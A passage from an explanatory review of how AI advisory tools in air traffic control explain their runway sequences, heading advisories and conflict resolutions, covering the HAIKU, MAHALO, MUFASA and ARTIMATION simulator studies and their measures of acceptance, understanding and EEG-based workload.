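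Other changes are hardly worth explaining. If M1's predicted time slips from 20 seconds to 41, the optimiser will put M2 ahead of it to save one second, since M2 can land at 40. "M1 later than expected" would be a faithful account of the swap, but the controller would have been better off without the swap or the text. Displaying the saving would at least show that the change can be ignored, but suppressing changes below some minimum benefit would be simpler. A hazard review that HAIKU held with three tower controllers and a supervisor led to related ideas, including a short grace period before a new order appears and a limit of three strips per change, so that one change doesn't set off a cascade. Sekine and colleagues also capped the number of runway changes the Tokyo arrival manager may recommend per hour, though their aim was to protect traffic on the other runway.

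ISA has no accept button. If the controller disagrees with the new order, they clear KLM321 for take-off as originally planned, and the program restores the old order. If they do nothing, the strips stop blinking after ten seconds and the new order stays. This saves a click at a busy moment, but it means that no response counts as acceptance. In a scenario described by Stroeve and colleagues, ISA moves a departure ahead of an arrival while something near the runway distracts the controller. The controller then looks back, follows the order on the display and clears the departure a little late. By then the arriving aircraft is too close and has to go around. The blinking lasts about as long as a level 2 text may take to read, so a controller who looks up after eight seconds has little time to connect the text to the blinking strips. Keeping the change marked until one of the affected aircraft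 receives a clearance would help in this case.

### Eight controllers at 40 movements an hour

HAIKU had tested its tower explanations once by February 2024, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1* in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results. The final validation followed in spring 2025. Eight tower controllers, with 3 to 17 years' experience, took part one at a time in a full-scale training simulator of the Alicante tower. Each learned to use ISA, which ran on a laptop, and then handled a long session that included a period with 40 landings and take-offs an hour. They could use ISA or ignore it. Interviewers then asked them how useful and accurate it had been.

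The reaction was mostly favourable. All eight agreed that ISA adapted properly when they departed from its sequence. They found the explanations clear and, with some exceptions, well timed. They most valued its warnings of possible runway conflicts, which they treated as an additional safety net.

Controllers called the explanations clear but still found them too long, even though the design allowed less than ten seconds for the text they would need most. They wanted the hover texts shortened or replaced by symbols, less detail by default at levels 3 and 4, and concise explanations given priority in heavy traffic. Some wanted the explanation earlier, to leave more time to react. Controllers also asked what the blinking and the exclamation marks meant.

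Stroeve and colleagues report these results as summaries of interview answers. They do not report workload scores, how often controllers followed the proposed order, or how often anyone opened each level of explanation. The closest they come to a workload result is a remark, in a separate safety review with a single expert, that two simulations had shown a beneficial effect. Acceptance would be hard to count anyway, because a controller who does nothing may have agreed with the new order or may not have seen it. The trial therefore shows that eight controllers were content to work with layered explanations. Like CODA's evaluation, it did not compare decisions made with and without explanations, so it is still unknown whether the layers improved them.

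The trial also did not test whether controllers notice when ISA is wrong, although the hazard review had recommended doing so. The review's participants considered a false alarm, in which ISA reorders the traffic for no good reason, more serious than a missed alarm. A false alarm could produce a dangerous order and damage trust, while the controller would probably spot a fast arrival that ISA missed. By the end of the review, participants were confident that they could compensate for such failures. They also proposed working without ISA from time to time to keep their skills and avoid complacency. Stroeve and colleagues recommend adding deliberately wrong advice to future simulations and an indicator of certainty to the display.

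### Why controllers override the sequence

Some of the eight thought ISA a bit conservative, and Stroeve and colleagues rate its effect on efficiency as neutral. This is odd, because the program's stated aim is to free the runway as soon as possible. If the solver has found the best order under its assumptions, a controller can free the runway sooner only by assuming something different, such as a shorter gap or an earlier landing time. In the three-aircraft example, a controller who accepts 65 seconds between aircraft instead of the program's 75 would finish at 150 seconds instead of 170. The controller can't see this difference in the phrase "Expected time to use the runway", but would see it at once in "75 seconds behind M2". The controller could then correct the gap, which is adjustable in ISA, or decide that the longer gap is justified.

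Stroeve and colleagues attribute the complaint to differences in working style, and suggest that ISA would have to learn each controller's habits to become more efficient. They also note that if an accident happened after a controller had tuned the program to smaller margins, this could count against both the controller and the organisation that allowed it. Personal settings would also complicate the explanations, because two controllers could receive different sequences for the same traffic, and each explanation would have to account for the controller's own settings as well as the traffic.

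Controllers can also override the software because they have information it lacks. The best evidence comes from a NASA simulation of Phoenix arrivals, run in September 2013, which recorded both what the arrival coordinator did and what he thought. *Evaluation of an Arrival Coordinator Position in a Terminal Metering Environment*, by Kupfer, Mercer and colleagues, describes how a retired controller with 29 years' experience adjusted the landing schedule and agreed changes with the other controllers. He could also change landing times that the software had already frozen. Four one-hour runs with landings towards the east had 12 changes to frozen times in total. Four runs with landings towards the west had 92, including 15 that were side effects of two of his actions. Each run had about 64 flights.

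Only the westward runs included slower propeller aircraft that approached by routes missing from the software. The software calculated unreliable times for them, so the coordinator removed them from the schedule and moved other flights to make room. The simulation exaggerated the problem somewhat, because such flights normally wait on the ground until the coordinator has a slot for them, but in the simulation they took off without waiting. The simulation also involved only one coordinator. Even so, Kupfer and colleagues report that he had high comfort and confidence with the system, which suggests that frequent overrides needn't mean distrust. He seems to have known where the software was unreliable and worked around it.

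An explanation could supply that kind of knowledge to people with less experience. A note that the schedule leaves out two approaching aircraft would be more useful to a coordinator than a justification of the scheduled times. ISA's design team acknowledged that controllers can't see which data the program has ignored. The flight data ISA receives include an emergency flag, but the safety review found that the project had not yet analysed how ISA would cope with a declared fuel emergency or a hijacking.

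Controllers may also disregard good advice because of where it is displayed. Rossi (2024), in *Human-Centred Design in Air Traffic Control Systems*, a master's thesis written with the Italian provider ENAV, found that arrival managers are used less because controllers are slow to accept them, and blamed mainly the interface. The recommended delay appeared on the arrival manager's own screen and not in the aircraft's label on the radar, so controllers had to look away from the traffic to find it. Rossi proposed putting the delay in the label, with a colour to show its size. Only two controllers answered the questionnaire about the new design, but the Madrid controllers in TAPAS also preferred advice on the radar display. The problem is probably worse in a tower, because the controller also has to watch the runway through the window. To read ISA's hover text, a controller has to use the mouse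 as well as look at the screen, which may be one reason the Alicante controllers asked for symbols.

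## Explaining a vector: the MAHALO experiments

The Alicante controllers could compare a proposed runway time with their own estimate. A proposed heading is harder to check, because the controller must work out how close it will bring the aircraft to others. MAHALO, a European project that ended in 2022, tested two remedies in simulated en-route traffic, drawing the constraints on the radar screen and adapting the advice to the individual controller. Neither worked as simply as expected, and the reasons cast doubt on the common practice of judging explanations by how often people accept the advice.

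### Drawing the headings that lead to a conflict

The solution space diagram, a display from Delft University of Technology, covers all headings at once, whereas the CPA formulas test one at a time. When the controller selects an aircraft, a ring appears around it. Direction from the centre represents heading, and distance from the centre represents speed. The software colours in the no-go zones, which are the combinations of heading and speed that would bring the aircraft too close to another. Any combination outside these zones is safe.

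Let d be the present distance between aircraft A and B, and R the separation minimum. If both hold their course, they will pass within R of each other when A's velocity relative to B points within an angle α of the straight line from A to B, where

sin α = R / d

The relative velocities that meet this condition form a wedge. Adding B's velocity to each one gives the corresponding heading and speed for A, so the wedge appears on the diagram as a triangle with its tip at B's velocity.

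In the earlier example of crossing aircraft, A flies east and B flies north, both at 480 knots, and they start 56.6 nautical miles apart. With a 5-mile minimum, α is about 5.1 degrees. Each degree that A turns here rotates its relative velocity by only half a degree, so at 480 knots the no-go zone extends about 10.1 degrees to either side of A's present heading. This is why a 10-degree turn fell just short of the minimum and a 15-degree turn cleared it. A could also stay on its heading and slow to about 400 knots, but en-route controllers seldom have that option. *Strategic Conformance*, Westin's 2017 doctoral thesis from Delft, explains that aircraft at high altitude fly close to their performance limits and can't change speed much. The version of the diagram in Westin's first experiment therefore showed only a band of headings at the aircraft's current speed, with yellow for conflicts two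 to five minutes away and red for closer ones.

With some training, a controller can use the triangles to judge where other aircraft are. Each triangle points roughly towards the aircraft that causes it, and nearby aircraft produce wider triangles than distant ones. The no-go zone also widens as the controller waits. In the example, it reaches about 25 degrees to either side after three minutes without an instruction. If a third aircraft, C, blocks the left turn, its triangle covers the headings on that side, and the controller can see why the software advised a right turn.

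But like the CPA, the diagram gives no reason to prefer one safe heading to another, and it doesn't show how the software chose. The software draws the zones from the positions and speeds of the traffic, so they would look the same if the advisory came from the program that had merely learned to turn eastbound aircraft right. Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, call this "domain" transparency, as opposed to "agent" transparency, which concerns the software's own rationale.

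The gap between the two should be smaller if the software chooses its advice from the same space the controller sees. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) have moved in this direction with an algorithm that extends the solution space from single headings to whole conflict-free paths. They designed it to be interpretable and fast enough for live control.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

MAHALO's interest in conformance came from an earlier project, MUFASA. Controllers had resisted several advanced conflict tools, and one suspected reason was that the software solved conflicts differently than they did. Nobody could build a machine that solved conflicts exactly as controllers did, so the MUFASA team faked one to find out whether controllers would accept its advice.

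Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland, nearly all working or training in en-route control, first resolved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenarios. About three weeks later they repeated the scenarios, which the researchers had disguised by rotating the airspace and renaming its entry and exit points. This time a supposedly automated aid offered solutions. Half were recordings of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest were different but workable solutions from a colleague. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

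The controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues', and responded about a second faster to their own (4.9 seconds against 5.9). Acceptance was also higher in complex scenarios (74.6 per cent) than in simple ones (57.0 per cent), and Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not evaluate the advice fully. Familiarity and workload each raised acceptance by about 18 percentage points, although neither makes an advisory better.

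The controllers also rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions. In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reason in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, which tested fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each resolved the same right-angle conflict four times without being told it was a repeat. Seven always turned one aircraft behind the other, four always turned one in front, and three did each twice. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller's solution from three weeks ago may therefore differ from the one they would choose today, which could explain many of the rejections in MUFASA. This variation also makes conformance hard to define, since an advisory can match a controller's habit of passing behind but turn the aircraft the controller would have left alone.

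The same study tested whether a fuller display helps by having the trainees use both the heading band and the full triangles. They reported that the triangles made the reasons for an advisory much easier to understand. They accepted 26 of 36 advisories, with no difference between the displays. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20, although two people said in the questionnaire that they had accepted advisories they did not agree with. The groups were very small, but the results show that people can feel they understand advice better without accepting it more often, and that they can accept advice they disagree with.

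### Three kinds of advice on three displays

MAHALO varied conformance and transparency together. Westin, Borst and colleagues reported the results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022). Thirty-four controllers took part in Italy and Sweden. The researchers excluded two because of errors in their data and analysed the other 32. The 18 in Italy had an average of 21 years' experience, and the 14 in Sweden had an average of 17.

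Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, working through six scenarios six times each. In every scenario, two aircraft at the same altitude were on course to collide. Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned for the main experiment, which used two of the six scenarios, one with flight paths crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees. Software now handled the routine work, such as accepting flights from the previous sector, and proposed a heading for one of the two aircraft. The controller could accept the heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Controllers in Sweden could also reject the proposed heading and work with the other aircraft.

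The advice came from three sources:

- Personal advisories imitated the individual controller. The researchers had tried to train a neural network for each person, but there was too little data for the networks to learn reliably. They instead constructed each personal model from patterns in the controller's six solutions to the same conflict.
- Group advisories came from a network trained on all the controllers' solutions, 720 of them for the Italian trial and 1,296, including the Italian ones, for the Swedish trial. The network received the conflict as a small image of the solution space diagram.
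- Optimised advisories ignored the controllers' habits. A program learned by trial and reward when to act and how much separation to aim for, with the goals of keeping the aircraft apart and staying close to the planned route. An existing algorithm, which treats other aircraft as repelling charges and the destination as an attracting one, then worked out the heading.

There were also three displays, the simplest of which showed the advised heading as a line. The second added the solution space diagram, and the third added a short text that included the target separation, the distance at which the two aircraft would pass. Each controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display in both scenarios, for a total of 18 runs per controller.

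For the optimised advisories, the text was faithful because the target separation was one of the settings the program had learned to choose. But the text did not explain why the program had chosen a particular separation, such as 6.6 nautical miles, or why it had picked one aircraft over the other. For the group advisories, the diagram showed the controller much the same picture as the network had received, but not which parts of it had affected the result.

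### Results that changed between Italy and Sweden

After responding to each advisory, the controllers rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. The kind of advice clearly affected their agreement in three of the four combinations of country and scenario, but the kind they agreed with most varied between combinations.

| Trial | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|
| Italy, 68-degree crossing | Optimised higher than personal and group |
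| Italy, 134-degree crossing | No overall difference between the three |
| Sweden, 68-degree crossing | Personal and optimised higher than group |
| Sweden, 134-degree crossing | Personal and group higher than optimised |

The controllers' changes to the advice followed a similar pattern. In the Italian 68-degree scenario, they altered the separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles when the advice was optimised and 1.62 when it was personal. In Sweden, the averages for the same scenario were 2.02 nautical miles for optimised advice and 0.70 for personal, but the pairwise differences there were not statistically significant.

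Differences in the optimised advice probably explain much of this. In Italy, the program intervened 20 seconds into the scenario with a turn of around 15 degrees, aiming for 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles of separation. In Sweden, where the researchers had given it different options, it waited 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles. In the example of the crossing aircraft, a separation of 6.6 miles requires a turn of about 13 degrees if the controller acts at once, while 10.5 miles requires about 31 degrees if the controller waits 90 seconds. Controllers could easily like one kind of advice and dislike the other, whatever they think of optimisation.

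A worse problem with the personal advice is that it does not seem to have been conformal. Controllers also rated how closely the system's solution matched what they would have done. In the Italian 68-degree scenario, they gave the optimised advisories higher scores than the personal ones, which were supposed to copy their own solutions. The copies may have been poor, since six solutions are not many to find a pattern in, and Westin and colleagues found that most controllers had varied the aircraft, the direction and the separation from one repetition to the next. Or controllers may have seen a neat solution and believed they would have thought of it. Either way, this Italian result is weak evidence against conformance.

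The project's own accounts summarise these results differently. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the final report summary, acknowledges that personalisation had no uniform effect. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) states that the project showed personalisation makes advice more acceptable. The MUFASA replays support that claim better than MAHALO does. A later European trial revisited the question with eight en-route controllers, who worked with a conflict detection tool alone, with advice learned from real controllers' decisions, and with advice based on expert judgement. According to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, considered it too early to give results.

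In MAHALO, adding transparency with the diagram and the text had no significant effect on agreement, workload, response time or the size of the controllers' corrections, averaged over the three kinds of advice. The display's effect depended on the kind of advice in only one case, the Italian 134-degree scenario, where agreement with group advisories rose as the display became fuller and agreement with personal and optimised advisories fell (p = .011 for the interaction). This is weak evidence, because testing four measures in each of four trials gave sixteen chances to find an interaction. If the display never mattered and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would turn up about one time in six.

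The experiment had even less chance of showing whether the fuller displays improved understanding. The controllers rated the statement "I can understand why the system suggested that solution" from 1 to 6, and the researchers compared all nine combinations of advice and display in a single test, which can show that some combinations differ but not that the display caused the difference. A heading that separates two converging aircraft is also nearly self-explanatory to someone with 17 years' experience, and many of the scores were close to the maximum even without the fuller displays. In the Swedish 68-degree scenario, the middle half of the ratings for personal advice lay between 5 and 6 when the controller saw only a line.

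### How far apart each controller likes them

The display's average effect may have been small because the same information pleased some controllers and put others off. The researchers noticed that controllers differed in how much separation they had left in the manual session, so for each scenario they split the controllers at each site into two equal groups by how close their usual separation was to the target of the optimised advice.

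The difference is clearest in the Italian 134-degree scenario. With the text on the screen, the controllers whose habits were close to the target changed the separation by a median of zero, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. In Sweden, both groups thought the advice in the same scenario left too much room. With the text, one group cut the separation by a median of 1.05 nautical miles and the other by 3.24.

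In the Italian 68-degree scenario, when the display showed only a line, the controllers whose habits were further from the target agreed with the advice more than the others did. When the text gave the target, they agreed less than the others did, although this difference was not significant (p = .094). A plausible reason is that controllers can't judge the separation from a line precisely enough to object to it. In the crossing example, the turn for 6.6 miles and the turn for 8 miles differ by only 3 degrees. A controller who prefers 8 miles could easily accept the line for 6.6 miles, but would notice the number in the text.

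Westin and colleagues conclude that the response to optimised advice depends on how well it fits the controller's preferred separation, and that fuller displays tended to make the poorly matched group less favourable. The first conclusion has stronger support. The researchers compared the two groups on seven measures, with three displays, in four trials. About four of these 84 comparisons should be significant by chance, and the researchers report eleven, ten of which favour the well-matched group. The evidence for an effect of fuller displays is weaker, because only six of the eleven occurred with the text and four occurred with the bare line, so differences in preference affected the response even when the display showed no numbers. The researchers also chose this analysis after looking at the data, and they name the Swedish 134-degree scenario as an exception to the pattern. It is still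 reasonable to hypothesise that fuller displays strengthen objections, and a new experiment could test this by setting the target separation above or below each controller's usual separation.

If preferences do matter this much, the separation should be easy to adjust. The researchers suggest letting controllers tune it within an otherwise optimised system. A controller who prefers 10 miles would then receive a 10-mile solution, instead of correcting a 6.6-mile one every time. This seems more practical than imitating a controller's whole style of working, because an average separation is easier to estimate from a few solutions. It would be unwise to take the setting straight from these simulations, though, because controllers leave extra room partly for wind and slow pilot responses, which the simulations may not have included. MAHALO's *Project Deliverables* lists both among the simulator's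 features but notes that the project did not use all of them.

### Two aircraft and a paused simulator

The traffic was also much simpler than the situations in which controllers said they might need an explanation. Each conflict involved only two aircraft, although others were present, and software did the routine work. An explanation can alert a controller to something they have missed, but there is little to miss in a two-aircraft conflict. The solution space diagram should be most useful when a third or fourth aircraft blocks the obvious turn, a case MAHALO did not test.

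The experiment also didn't show how much an explanation adds to a busy controller's workload. The traffic kept moving while controllers read the text, but the simulator paused as soon as they responded to an advisory, for the ratings of agreement, similarity and understanding. The ratings gave them time to reflect on the advice that they wouldn't have at work. CORDIS also points out that a controller with an advisory has to understand it and compare it with their own plan, in addition to making the plan. That comparison could be awkward in MAHALO because some controllers prefer to turn both aircraft slightly, while each advisory, even a personal one, offered a single heading and never turned both.

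The experiment did not include deliberately unsafe advice. The controllers chose between workable solutions, so when they changed one, it was usually because they preferred something else, not because they had found an error.

### Why acceptance is the wrong measure

The MAHALO researchers had expected controllers to respond more favourably to fuller displays. When this did not happen, they questioned the expectation. An explanation should raise acceptance of good advice and lower acceptance of bad advice. In the CORDIS summary's thought experiment, the software works poorly and the display reveals this, so controllers should reject more of its advice. A designer who had promised higher acceptance would count that display as a failure. Westin and colleagues add that controllers disagree about what a good solution is, so even a sound advisory may lose support when people see what it aims for.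 They conclude that the purpose of transparency is to help controllers understand the advice well enough to decide whether it suits the situation.

The objection to acceptance as a measure is convincing. Suppose a program gives 100 advisories, of which 10 are unsafe. With one display, controllers accept all 100. With another, they reject 9 of the unsafe ones but also 6 sound ones, so they accept 85. The first display has the higher acceptance rate, although controllers using it accept ten unsafe advisories instead of one. Accepting advice that one should have rejected is overreliance, but it counts as success when acceptance is the measure. The MUFASA results also show that acceptance can rise because the advice looks familiar or because the controller has no time to think. For this reason, Westin warns that personalised systems can gain trust regardless of how well they perform.

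Understanding is a better aim, but MAHALO's way of measuring it has a similar weakness. A controller who reports understanding an advisory has found some reason for it plausible, but that reason may be wrong. The controllers' preferences also seem to have influenced their ratings. In the Italian 68-degree scenario, both groups saw the same text with the optimised advice, but those whose habits matched the target rated their understanding higher (p = .031). The others may have understood what the program was doing but not seen why anyone would want it.

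It would be more informative to ask controllers to predict what the software will do. After several explained advisories, the experimenter could show a new conflict and ask which way the program will turn the aircraft, or what it will do if aircraft C disappears. A controller who wrongly believed that the program that tends to turn aircraft right was avoiding C would get the second question wrong. The purpose of predicting accurately is to help controllers accept sound advice and refuse bad advice, so an experiment also needs to include some bad advice and measure how often controllers accept each kind.

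Cocchioni and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same project. They sort systems by whether the software does the right thing and whether the controller understands why, and conclude that highly personalised advice with little transparency brings the greatest benefit. As long as the system is doing the right thing, they write, "transparency is not required". This is true of any single good advisory, but the controller doesn't know in advance which advisories are good. A controller whose own plan matches the advice will probably take the match as confirmation, and software that imitates the controller will often match a mistaken plan too. If the controller has overlooked aircraft C, a program that has learned to make the same turn offers no protection. The argument also relies on acceptance and agreement, which the MAHALO data showed to be poor measures of a display.

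The two positions are easier to reconcile in practice. Both hold that explanations are most useful when the advice differs from what the controller would have done, and that the system should say why its solution is better. None of the three displays did this. In the crossing example, suppose the program aims for a separation of 6.6 nautical miles and the controller prefers 10. Over a 50-mile stretch with a matching leg back, the wider turn adds about 2 miles, or 15 seconds of flight. A message such as "6.6 miles apart; 10 would add 2 miles to the route" lets the controller weigh the extra separation against the longer route. A controller who is worried about wind may well decide that the extra room is worth 15 seconds and change the heading. An acceptance rate would count that change against the explanation, even though the explanation had helped the controller decide.

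## Comparing no explanation, heat maps and storyboards: the ARTIMATION experiment

In 2022, another European project, ARTIMATION, tested a storyboard that showed controllers a worse alternative beside the advised solution, a comparison that none of MAHALO's displays had made. The project compared the storyboard with a heat map and a display that gave no explanation, again using the task of resolving en-route conflicts by vectoring. The experts chose the display with no explanation, mainly because it saved time. A later analysis of their brain activity suggested that the heat map had taken less mental effort.

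### One solution shown in three ways

The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many rounds. Each candidate was a set of flight paths for the aircraft involved. The program scored each set on how long any conflict lasted, how long the paths were and how many orders the controller would have to give. In each round, it kept mostly the better sets, combined and altered them, and scored the results. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways of displaying the best-scoring set.

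The first display, which the researchers called the black box, shows the controller what to do. It draws the solution, marking where to give each order and in what sequence, and prints the smallest distance between the aircraft. In the earlier example of the crossing aircraft, it would show a right turn of 15 degrees for A and a smallest distance of 7.4 nautical miles between A and B.

The heat map adds the paths that the algorithm tried, with areas shown in green if their paths keep the aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart and in red if they don't. The controller can see where else an aircraft could go and how long a turn can be delayed before the area changes from green to red. In the example, green would begin about 14 degrees to either side of A's heading. Turns between 10 and 14 degrees would be red even though they satisfy the 5-mile minimum, so red doesn't always mean a loss of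 separation.

MAHALO's solution space diagram was drawn from the traffic alone. The heat map is drawn from the program's own search, so it shows more faithfully what the program evaluated, but it leaves out the scores. Two green paths look equally good even if one is longer or takes two more orders. A flat map is also hard to read when a solution moves several aircraft. If A and B each turn right by 7.5 degrees, they pass 7.4 miles apart, but if only A turns, they pass 3.7 miles apart. A's path is therefore both green and red, and the controller has to remember that an overlap means "safe if the other aircraft turns enough".

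The storyboard is a series of pictures. It first shows the solution order by order, so the controller can see how it will unfold. In some cases it then shows a less efficient alternative, to explain why that is not the solution. Finally, it shows what the controller would have to do after a delay. In the example, after two minutes A would need to turn about 24 degrees to pass B at 7 miles.

The alternative could be the shared turn, in which both aircraft divert. Over a 100-mile stretch with a matching leg back, diverting A alone adds 3.5 miles and takes two orders, while the shared turn adds only 1.7 miles in total but takes four. To judge the program's choice, a controller would need to know how many added miles the program counts as equal to one order.

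### At least thirty seconds to look

Twenty-one people took part at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Hurter and colleagues report 10 experts and 11 students in their abstract, but 11 experts and 10 students in their description of the sample. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) also report 11 experts and 10 students in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. They averaged 15 years' experience, and all but two had worked en route. The students were about to leave for their first control centres.

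For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of recorded traffic and studied one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds. They then drew the solution they would give and filled in a questionnaire. Each person saw three conflicts with each display, the first for practice. The researchers varied the order of the displays and made some conflicts harder by adding aircraft.

This is a reasonable way to compare displays, but it removes the difficulty controllers mention most, which is time pressure. One expert said that controllers have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool". Participants in the experiment had at least thirty seconds, with no pilots calling. The results also don't show how good the drawn solutions were or how quickly people reached them. "Performance" refers to participants' ratings of whether a display would make their work faster, more accurate or easier.

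### Harder to read, and no clearer about the reasons

All eleven experts said they preferred the solution alone, although one also liked the idea of the heat map. Of the ten students, six chose the solution alone for future use, three the heat map and one the storyboard. Hurter and colleagues also write that students generally favoured the heat map, which doesn't fit this count. The students rated every display as more acceptable than the experts did, and their ratings did not differ significantly between displays.

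*Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) had presented early results from nine of the experts. These results show most clearly what the explanations achieved. The ratings run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Conflict | Solution alone | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand | Easy | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
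| | Hard | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system generated it | Easy | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| | Hard | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The explanations made the solution harder to take in, and the experts didn't feel they understood the reasons any better. The second result is more disappointing, because the explanations were meant to give reasons. The 2024 analysis obscures this result by merging the two statements into one score. On that score, the solution alone rated higher than the storyboard (p = .030). For all eleven experts, the same paper gives averages of 4.0, 3.5 and 3.2 for understanding how the advice came about. These can't be averages of the second statement, because two more people could not have lowered the storyboard's figure that far, but they also show no advantage for the explanations.

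The debriefings suggest that controllers needed to see the algorithm's scores, which the heat map doesn't show. Experienced controllers noticed that the algorithm tended to move few aircraft, whereas they would often divert several so that no single flight bore the whole penalty. They were unsure which parameters it used. A line such as "A only: 2 orders. A and B: 4 orders, 1.8 miles shorter" would have shown them the trade-off between the number of orders and the distance flown, and a controller with little radio traffic could then have chosen to turn both aircraft.

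Both explanations also had practical faults. The heat map's coloured areas covered other information on the radar and made it hard to see which aircraft were in conflict. Controllers objected to the red, which on their displays means that immediate action is needed. They thought the storyboard would need a second screen, and worried that studying it would distract them from the rest of the sector. Students were more forgiving of the heat map and liked being able to work out their own solution from it, for example to avoid bad weather that the algorithm had not considered.

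### Doubting the machine or doubting oneself

Most participants saw little use for advice on a conflict between two aircraft. They were more willing to accept it in complex conflicts or under heavy workload, when a heat map or storyboard also takes longest to read. Controllers may therefore be most willing to accept advice in the situations where they are least able to check it.

Experts and students also responded differently when they disagreed with the machine. The experts compared its advice with their own solution and wanted proof that the machine's was better. The students gave both solutions equal weight and more often doubted their own when the two differed. Their openness is useful if the software is usually right, but it could lead a student to abandon a sound plan. Two controllers warned that trainees who use such a tool too early might copy its strategy before developing one of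 their own. Their warning complicates the common advice to keep explanations for training. However, the experts were on average 19 years older, so the experiment can't separate the effects of experience from those of age.

Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are not always necessary. They recommend leaving them out of decisions under time pressure and using them in training, in debriefing and when developers check the software. This agrees with what controllers said in the interviews and workshops. But the experimental evidence applies mainly to these two dense designs, which people used after little training and compared with a display close to the tools they already knew. The experiment also did not include deliberately bad advice, so it could not show whether the heat map would have helped anyone catch an error.

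The 2022 paper drew a more favourable conclusion, that explanations increase trust and awareness of the situation. The experts' average trust was 2.89 with the solution alone, 3.22 with the heat map and 3.11 with the storyboard. With only nine experts, differences this small are weak evidence, and trust did not differ significantly between displays in the full sample. MAHALO also found no overall benefit from fuller displays.

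### Estimating workload from brain activity

The participants also wore an electroencephalography (EEG) headset, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Five of its eight electrodes sat over the front of the head and three further back. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) used the recordings to compare the heat map with the solution alone, analysing one conflict per display.

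The method relies on two rhythms. As mental effort rises, theta waves tend to strengthen at the front of the brain, and the faster alpha waves weaken towards the back. The researchers divided one by the other:

workload index = frontal theta / parietal alpha

"Parietal" means the region towards the back of the head. If theta rises by 10 per cent and alpha falls by 10 per cent, the index rises by 22 per cent. The frequency of these rhythms varies between people, so each participant first sat for a minute with eyes closed while the headset measured their alpha peak. For someone with a peak at 10 hertz, theta covers 4 to 8 hertz and alpha 8 to 12.

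The workload index was lower with the heat map (p = .034). The drop was almost the same for experts and students, and the two groups did not differ significantly in overall workload. The published sums of squares imply an average drop of about a quarter of the standard deviation between people, which is fairly small. Cartocci and colleagues tested the effect of the display on four outcomes, and the workload result would not be significant after a standard correction for four tests.

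The participants did not rate their workload directly. The closest measure was their ratings of four statements about their work, including one that the tool would make it easier. The display had no significant effect on these ratings (p = .62), though students were much more positive than experts. In the debriefings, most controllers expected the fuller displays to take longer to check and so add to their workload. This need not contradict the EEG result, because the controllers were imagining a busy sector, while the EEG was recorded as they looked at a single conflict.

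The results on willingness to use the system are harder to reconcile. In their 2026 paper, Cartocci and colleagues report that the heat map made people more willing (p = .048). Hurter and colleagues had earlier combined the same two questionnaire statements, apparently from the same 21 people, and found the solution alone more acceptable than the heat map (p = .033). The test in the 2026 paper detects a difference but not its direction, and the other evidence favours Hurter and colleagues' finding. In the early results, the nine experts rated their wish to use the tool in future at 3.22 for the solution alone and 2.33 for the heat map.

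The researchers also calculated an index of attraction or aversion from the difference in alpha activity between the right and left sides of the front of the brain. Among the experts, the index was higher for the storyboard than for the solution alone (p = .088), although none of them had chosen the storyboard. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the index captured an instinctive liking that the experts later overruled on reflection, but chance explains the difference at least as well.

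### Less effort is not the same as understanding

An EEG index can track changes in effort without interrupting the task or relying on participants to judge their own mental state, but it can't show what they are thinking about. The heat map may have lowered the index because it reduced how much participants had to search, or because they looked at the colours and stopped checking the traffic.

A misleading explanation could have the same effect. If a controller wrongly believes that the program is advising a right turn to avoid aircraft C, when it tends to advise right turns anyway, the controller has less to work out than one who is still wondering about the advice. The index might well fall despite the misunderstanding.

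The index also measures mental effort at a given moment, not the total over time. If a display lowers effort by 10 per cent but takes twice as long to read, the controller does more mental work in total. Participants could move on after 30 seconds, but neither analysis reports how long they looked at each display.

Cartocci and colleagues suggest that heat maps could lead to quicker decisions and fewer mistakes, but they acknowledge that they had no data on speed, accuracy or errors, and that fatigue and stress can affect the EEG signal. A better test would combine the EEG index with prediction questions and bad advice, which MAHALO also lacked. Low effort would then be good evidence for a display if the answers were correct, and a warning if they were wrong.

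The distinction matters more if software acts on the signal. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, ARTIMATION also developed an interface that changes its level of transparency based on the operator's workload, stress and acceptance. If it were designed only to reduce workload, it could select whichever display made the controller stop checking.

### Explaining a predicted take-off delay

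ARTIMATION's second task was to predict how late a flight would take off, which helps with planning airport and airspace capacity. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Jmoona, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of explaining these predictions after a machine-learning model had made them. The project's methods included LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. The explanations successfully imitated the model's reasoning, but controllers preferred a version designed around the user and found it more usable. The evidence for this preference is limited, since CORDIS reports only nine participants in the offline evaluation of the delay tool.

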